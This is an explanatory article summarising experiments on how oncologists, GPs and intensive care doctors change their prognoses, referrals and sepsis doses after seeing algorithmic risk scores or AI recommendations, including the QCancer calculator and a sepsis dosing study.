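*The Impact of Machine Learning Mortality Risk Prediction on Clinician Prognostic Accuracy* surveyed 51 American oncologists in 2023 about three invented patients with advanced lung cancer. The oncologists estimated each patient's life expectancy in months, and said whether they would refer the patient to palliative care and whether they would discuss advance care planning, meaning the patient's wishes for future treatment. They then read one sentence from a hypothetical algorithm and answered again.

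The sentence gave a range of months, compared the patient with the doctor's other patients ("a poor prognosis"), or did both. The researchers counted an estimate as accurate if it was within 33% of a figure derived from a published prognostic index.

| What the oncologists saw | Accurate estimates | Change in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| No prediction | 54.9% | |
| Comparison with other patients | 56.8% | +2.0 (−11.1 to 15.0) |
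| Range of months | 82.3% | +27.4 (16.8 to 38.1) |
| Both | 88.2% | +33.4 (23.9 to 42.8) |

Absolute figures clearly helped more than comparisons, partly because an oncologist could copy them. When the index gave 21 months, the algorithm's range was 18 to 24 months, and any answer from about 14 to 28 months counted as accurate. A doctor who read only that the patient had "an intermediate prognosis" still had to estimate the number of months.

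The decisions hardly changed. Before seeing the algorithm's prediction, the oncologists recommended care planning in 81.7% of cases and palliative care in 69.9%. Afterwards, they changed about two of their 153 answers on care planning (1.3%) and about one of 153 on palliative care (0.7%).

The researchers suggest that the predictions may not have changed estimates enough to cross the doctors' thresholds for recommending care, that doctors may have stuck to their first decisions, or that they may have been considering limits on time and staff. The choice of patients also left little room for recommendations to change. For the patient with the worst prognosis, 98% of oncologists already recommended care planning and 94% palliative care. Fewer recommended them for the healthiest patient, at 65% and 43%, but learning that she would probably live for about three years gave doctors no new reason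 to refer her. Guidelines recommend both services for all three patients, so the reluctant doctors didn't need a more accurate prognosis to recommend them.

Predictions have had more effect in some real cancer clinics than in the survey. The same paper cites programmes that gave clinicians unexplained predictions as part of a behavioural intervention and had a positive effect on care planning and palliative care. Results have varied between deployments. A reminder may help doctors who already agree that a conversation is due but keep putting it off, a delay that didn't arise in the survey because saying yes took no time.

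### A cancer calculator in general practice

*Using cancer risk algorithms to improve risk estimates and referral decisions* (Kostopoulou, Arora and Pálfi, 2022) tested decisions that had more room to change. In the study, 157 general practitioners (GPs) in England each read 20 written cases of possible bowel cancer. For each case, they estimated the patient's chance of having cancer and rated how likely they were to make an urgent referral, on a five-point scale from "highly unlikely" to "highly likely". They then saw the estimate from QCancer, without being told the algorithm's name, and answered both questions again. QCancer's estimates ranged from 0.6% to 57%.

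*Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement* analyses the risk estimates from this experiment. The GPs' initial estimates were an average of 16.5 percentage points away from QCancer's, and they moved 10.2 points towards it. The GPs gave QCancer an average weight of 0.54, compared with the 0.44 that Bruun and colleagues found for an algorithm's survival estimates. But they ended up near the midpoint in only 12% of cases. They ignored QCancer in 29% and adopted its figure outright in 27%.

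The GPs gave the QCancer calculator's estimate only slightly less weight when it was far from their own. When the two estimates were close, each extra point of difference increased the GPs' revision by about 0.8 of a point. When the estimates were 40 points apart, each extra point increased it by about 0.6. The GPs therefore revised their estimates by more points when the calculator's estimate was further from theirs.

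Half the GPs had first read a description of the algorithm, which said that researchers had developed it from the records of 2.5 million patients and that it could distinguish patients with cancer from those without about 90% of the time. Of these GPs, 90% said they would definitely or probably trust its estimates. The description gave them a somewhat better opinion of the algorithm but had no detectable effect on their estimates or referrals. Explaining the individual score may not have helped either. Rago and colleagues report that in a follow-up experiment, showing GPs a chart of how much each feature contributed to the prediction did not improve their trust in the calculator or their use of it.

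After seeing QCancer's estimate, GPs changed their inclination to refer in 808 of 3,140 answers (26%). Most of these changes were small, such as from "likely" to "highly likely". GPs switched between being likely and unlikely to refer in only 95 answers (3%). Of these switches, 47 were away from referral and 48 towards it, so the share of patients whom GPs would probably refer barely changed, from 69% to 68%.

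The published totals imply that 77 of the 95 switches were to the decision that the 3% threshold supports and 18 were to the opposite one. If "uncertain" counts as inappropriate, the share of appropriate answers rose from 63% to 68%. About two-thirds of that improvement came from cases in which the GP was uncertain before or after seeing the calculator. An undecided doctor is probably close to her threshold, so a modest change in her estimate can be enough for her to decide.

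Many of the larger changes seem to have stayed above the 3% threshold for referral. When GPs became less inclined to refer, their average estimate fell from 22.6% to 7.6%, still more than twice the threshold. When they became more inclined, it rose from 12.4% to 27.5%, so it was already high enough for a referral. These are averages, and individual estimates may well have crossed 3%. The GPs may also not have had the threshold in mind, since the researchers hadn't told them about it and only four of the 94 who left comments mentioned it.

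GPs were also more likely to change their inclination to refer when they had underestimated the risk than when they had overestimated it, with odds about three times as high. One GP wrote that a low figure from the algorithm didn't really influence the answer but a high one did. Since GPs had overestimated the risk in 70% of cases, their caution about low figures limited how many unnecessary referrals the calculator could prevent.

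The GPs may also have learned from the calculator over time. In the second session, at least a day after the first, their estimates before they saw QCancer's figure were 1.6 points closer to it on average. If that learning lasts, using the calculator could improve decisions even about patients for whom GPs don't use it.

### The same risk and different decisions

In their 2025 experiment, Kostopoulou and colleagues investigated what determines a GP's threshold. They gave nine of the bowel cancer cases to 200 GPs who had not taken part before, and asked them to judge the risk as negligible, low, medium or high. After seeing the algorithm's estimate, GPs again changed their judgement of risk more often than their decision, keeping the same risk category in 65% of cases and the same referral answer in 75%.

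The GPs then answered general questions about the benefits and harms of referral. Those who saw greater benefits for patients were more likely to refer, even after the researchers adjusted for the GPs' risk estimates. So were those who thought missing a cancer was much worse than making an unnecessary referral. The algorithm did not detectably weaken the influence of these values.

The researchers also asked GPs how many patients without cancer they would accept referring to find one with it. The median answer was 33, or one cancer in 34 referrals (2.9%), which is close to the official threshold. But 17% of GPs would accept 90 or more, a rate of about 1% or less. The GPs' answers did not predict which patients they referred, so they may not have used any such number when deciding.

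Two GPs can accept the same risk score and make different decisions. One refers a patient with a 2% risk because she is most worried about missing a cancer, and another doesn't because an unnecessary referral would delay someone else's appointment. Displaying the score more prominently or explaining it more clearly won't settle this, because the GPs disagree about how to weigh a missed cancer against delays for other patients.

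### Advice about the treatment itself

A recommendation leaves the doctor less to work out than a risk score because it names an action. Small effects are also easier to detect in doses than in referrals, because a doctor who is slightly persuaded can give slightly more of a drug, whereas a GP has to either refer the patient or not.

*Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 86 intensive care doctors in the UK chose doses of fluid and vasopressor for patients with sepsis, based on data from real past patients. Each doctor saw different patients under each of four conditions: no advice, a plot of the doses other doctors had given to similar patients, an AI's recommended doses, and the AI's doses with an explanation. The table shows how far doses differed, in either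 direction, from those chosen for the same patients without advice.

| Advice | Difference in fluid (ml an hour) | Difference in vasopressor (micrograms per kg a minute) |
|---|---|---|
| Other doctors' doses | 70 (p = 0.872) | 0.04 (p = 0.201) |
| AI recommendation | 90 (p = 0.002) | 0.05 (p = 0.010) |
| AI recommendation with explanation | 85 (p = 0.007) | 0.05 (p = 0.002) |

The AI's recommendations changed what doctors prescribed, and adding an explanation had no further detectable effect. Seeing other doctors' doses had no reliable effect, even though the average differences in dose look similar for the two kinds of advice. Some difference would appear even without advice, because two groups of doctors treating the same patient rarely choose identical doses.

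The doctors may have responded more to the AI than to their peers because its message was simpler. The AI gave one dose in plain text, while the peer display gave a whole distribution, so the comparison doesn't show that doctors listen to AI more than to their peers. The explanation was also a poor test of whether reasons influence doctors. It listed the five features on which the patient most resembled the average member of a group of similar patients, but gave no reason why that group should get a particular dose. Some doctors commented that the features made no physiological sense.

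Neither doctors' ratings of the explanation's usefulness, about 2 out of 5, nor their attitude to AI predicted how closely they followed the explained advice. Because nobody knows the best dose for many patients with sepsis, the experiment can show that treatment choices changed but not whether they improved.

### Risk scores and other cues in sepsis care

*Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (2026) broke AI advice into eight kinds of cue, including risk scores, unusual features of the patient, what other doctors had done, and recommended plans, and combined these into seven displays. In think-aloud sessions, 25 doctors training in intensive care each chose treatments for four complex patients from hospital records. Each doctor had a different AI display for each of three patients and none for the fourth.

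Just mentioning a treatment seemed to make doctors more likely to consider it. One patient, a man in his 70s, was retaining fluid and needed more oxygen. Of the 19 doctors whose display mentioned diuretics, drugs that remove fluid, 12 considered starting them and nine of those 12 decided to. Only one of the six doctors without an AI display considered them. Some of the displays only listed diuretics among the options, without recommending them.

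Risk scores influenced treatment less directly. A very high or low score could make a doctor more confident in a plan she already had. A middling score sometimes led her to gather information first, such as by giving a small amount of fluid and watching the response. Some doctors thought the risk of death was the wrong thing to predict. One cared more about how to get patients off vasopressors, and a doctor can't learn that from a mortality score.

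Information about the patient could also change a treatment plan, even when it didn't recommend a treatment. For a woman in her 60s, one display flagged a history of heart valve disease, which is a reason to be careful with fluids. Four of the five doctors who saw the flag looked for more evidence, found that her heart now seemed to be working well, and felt able to give more fluid. The researchers saw no influence from a list of features on which the patient resembled similar patients. That list was close to the explanation in the dosing experiment.

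These patterns suggest that a display changes treatment most easily when it adds an option or a fact the doctor had overlooked. This is tentative because only five or six doctors saw each display for a given patient, most displays combined several cues, and the researchers did not set out to measure effects. Doctors also resisted much of the advice. All six who saw a recommendation to withdraw a second vasopressor accepted it, but most doctors thought that was right anyway.

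### Fear of blame for ignoring a flag

A doctor may also act on a score, whether or not she believes it, because she is afraid to ignore it. If the woman with pneumonia dies on the ward, the record may show that a red 60% was on the screen and that the doctor dismissed it.

In the threshold formula, this fear adds a personal cost, L, to leaving a flagged patient without treatment that she turns out to need:

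threshold = H / (H + B + L)

If H and B are equal and L is twice as large as either, the threshold falls from 50% to 25%. The doctor who puts the woman's risk at 32% now moves her to intensive care, although the doctor's estimate hasn't changed. She would keep an identical patient on the ward if that patient had not been flagged. Fear of blame for following a bad recommendation would raise the threshold, because it makes unnecessary treatment worse for the doctor.

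How the score is displayed could affect this pressure. If the software records that a doctor dismissed an alert, she can't easily say later that she never saw it. There is more doubt about whether she saw a small number at the edge of the screen. An explanation might make a score easier to override, because a doctor who discovers the slipped probe from it can write down why she rejected the 60%.

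Evidence on whether fear of blame affects clinicians' decisions is limited and mixed. Some prescribers who use NarxCare fear investigation, but in the 2025 referral experiment, GPs' views of the benefits and harms to themselves or their practice did not detectably predict their decisions. Kostopoulou and colleagues acknowledge that hypothetical cases may have minimised outside pressures. Such cases are a poor way to measure how much fear of blame matters, because there is no real patient who could complain or sue.

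### From written cases to patients

The results for oncologists, GPs and intensive care doctors all come from decisions that affected nobody's care. The sepsis researchers followed six hospital teams on their morning rounds to learn how the teams made decisions, but this was before they showed doctors any of the AI displays.

Evidence from practice is mixed. Kostopoulou and colleagues cite a cohort study in which GPs ordered more investigations and diagnosed more cancers after their clinics received a risk tool. A randomised trial of educational materials that included such tools found no effect on time to diagnosis. Many GPs never reach the first of the three steps. Of the 157 GPs in the 2022 experiment, 47 knew of a cancer calculator in their practice's software, and 19 of those never used it. According to *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, early detection systems for sepsis have helped patients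 only modestly, largely because they don't consistently change what clinicians do.

The Vanderbilt trial of two displays reported patient outcomes but was too small to show whether the pop-up helped. The overdose trial will measure prescriptions, and a change in prescribing does not establish that patients benefit.

Detecting a benefit is difficult because the effect shrinks at every step. Suppose a new display leads doctors to notice the scores of 80 more patients in every 100 with a high score. They revise their estimates enough to matter for 40 of them, and change treatment for 20. If the new treatment cuts those patients' risk of death from 10% to 8%, deaths among all 100 fall from 10 to 9.6. A trial would need about 87,000 high-score patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. A smaller trial could still record how many patients reach each step, so the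 hospital would know whether to change the display, the score or the treatment.
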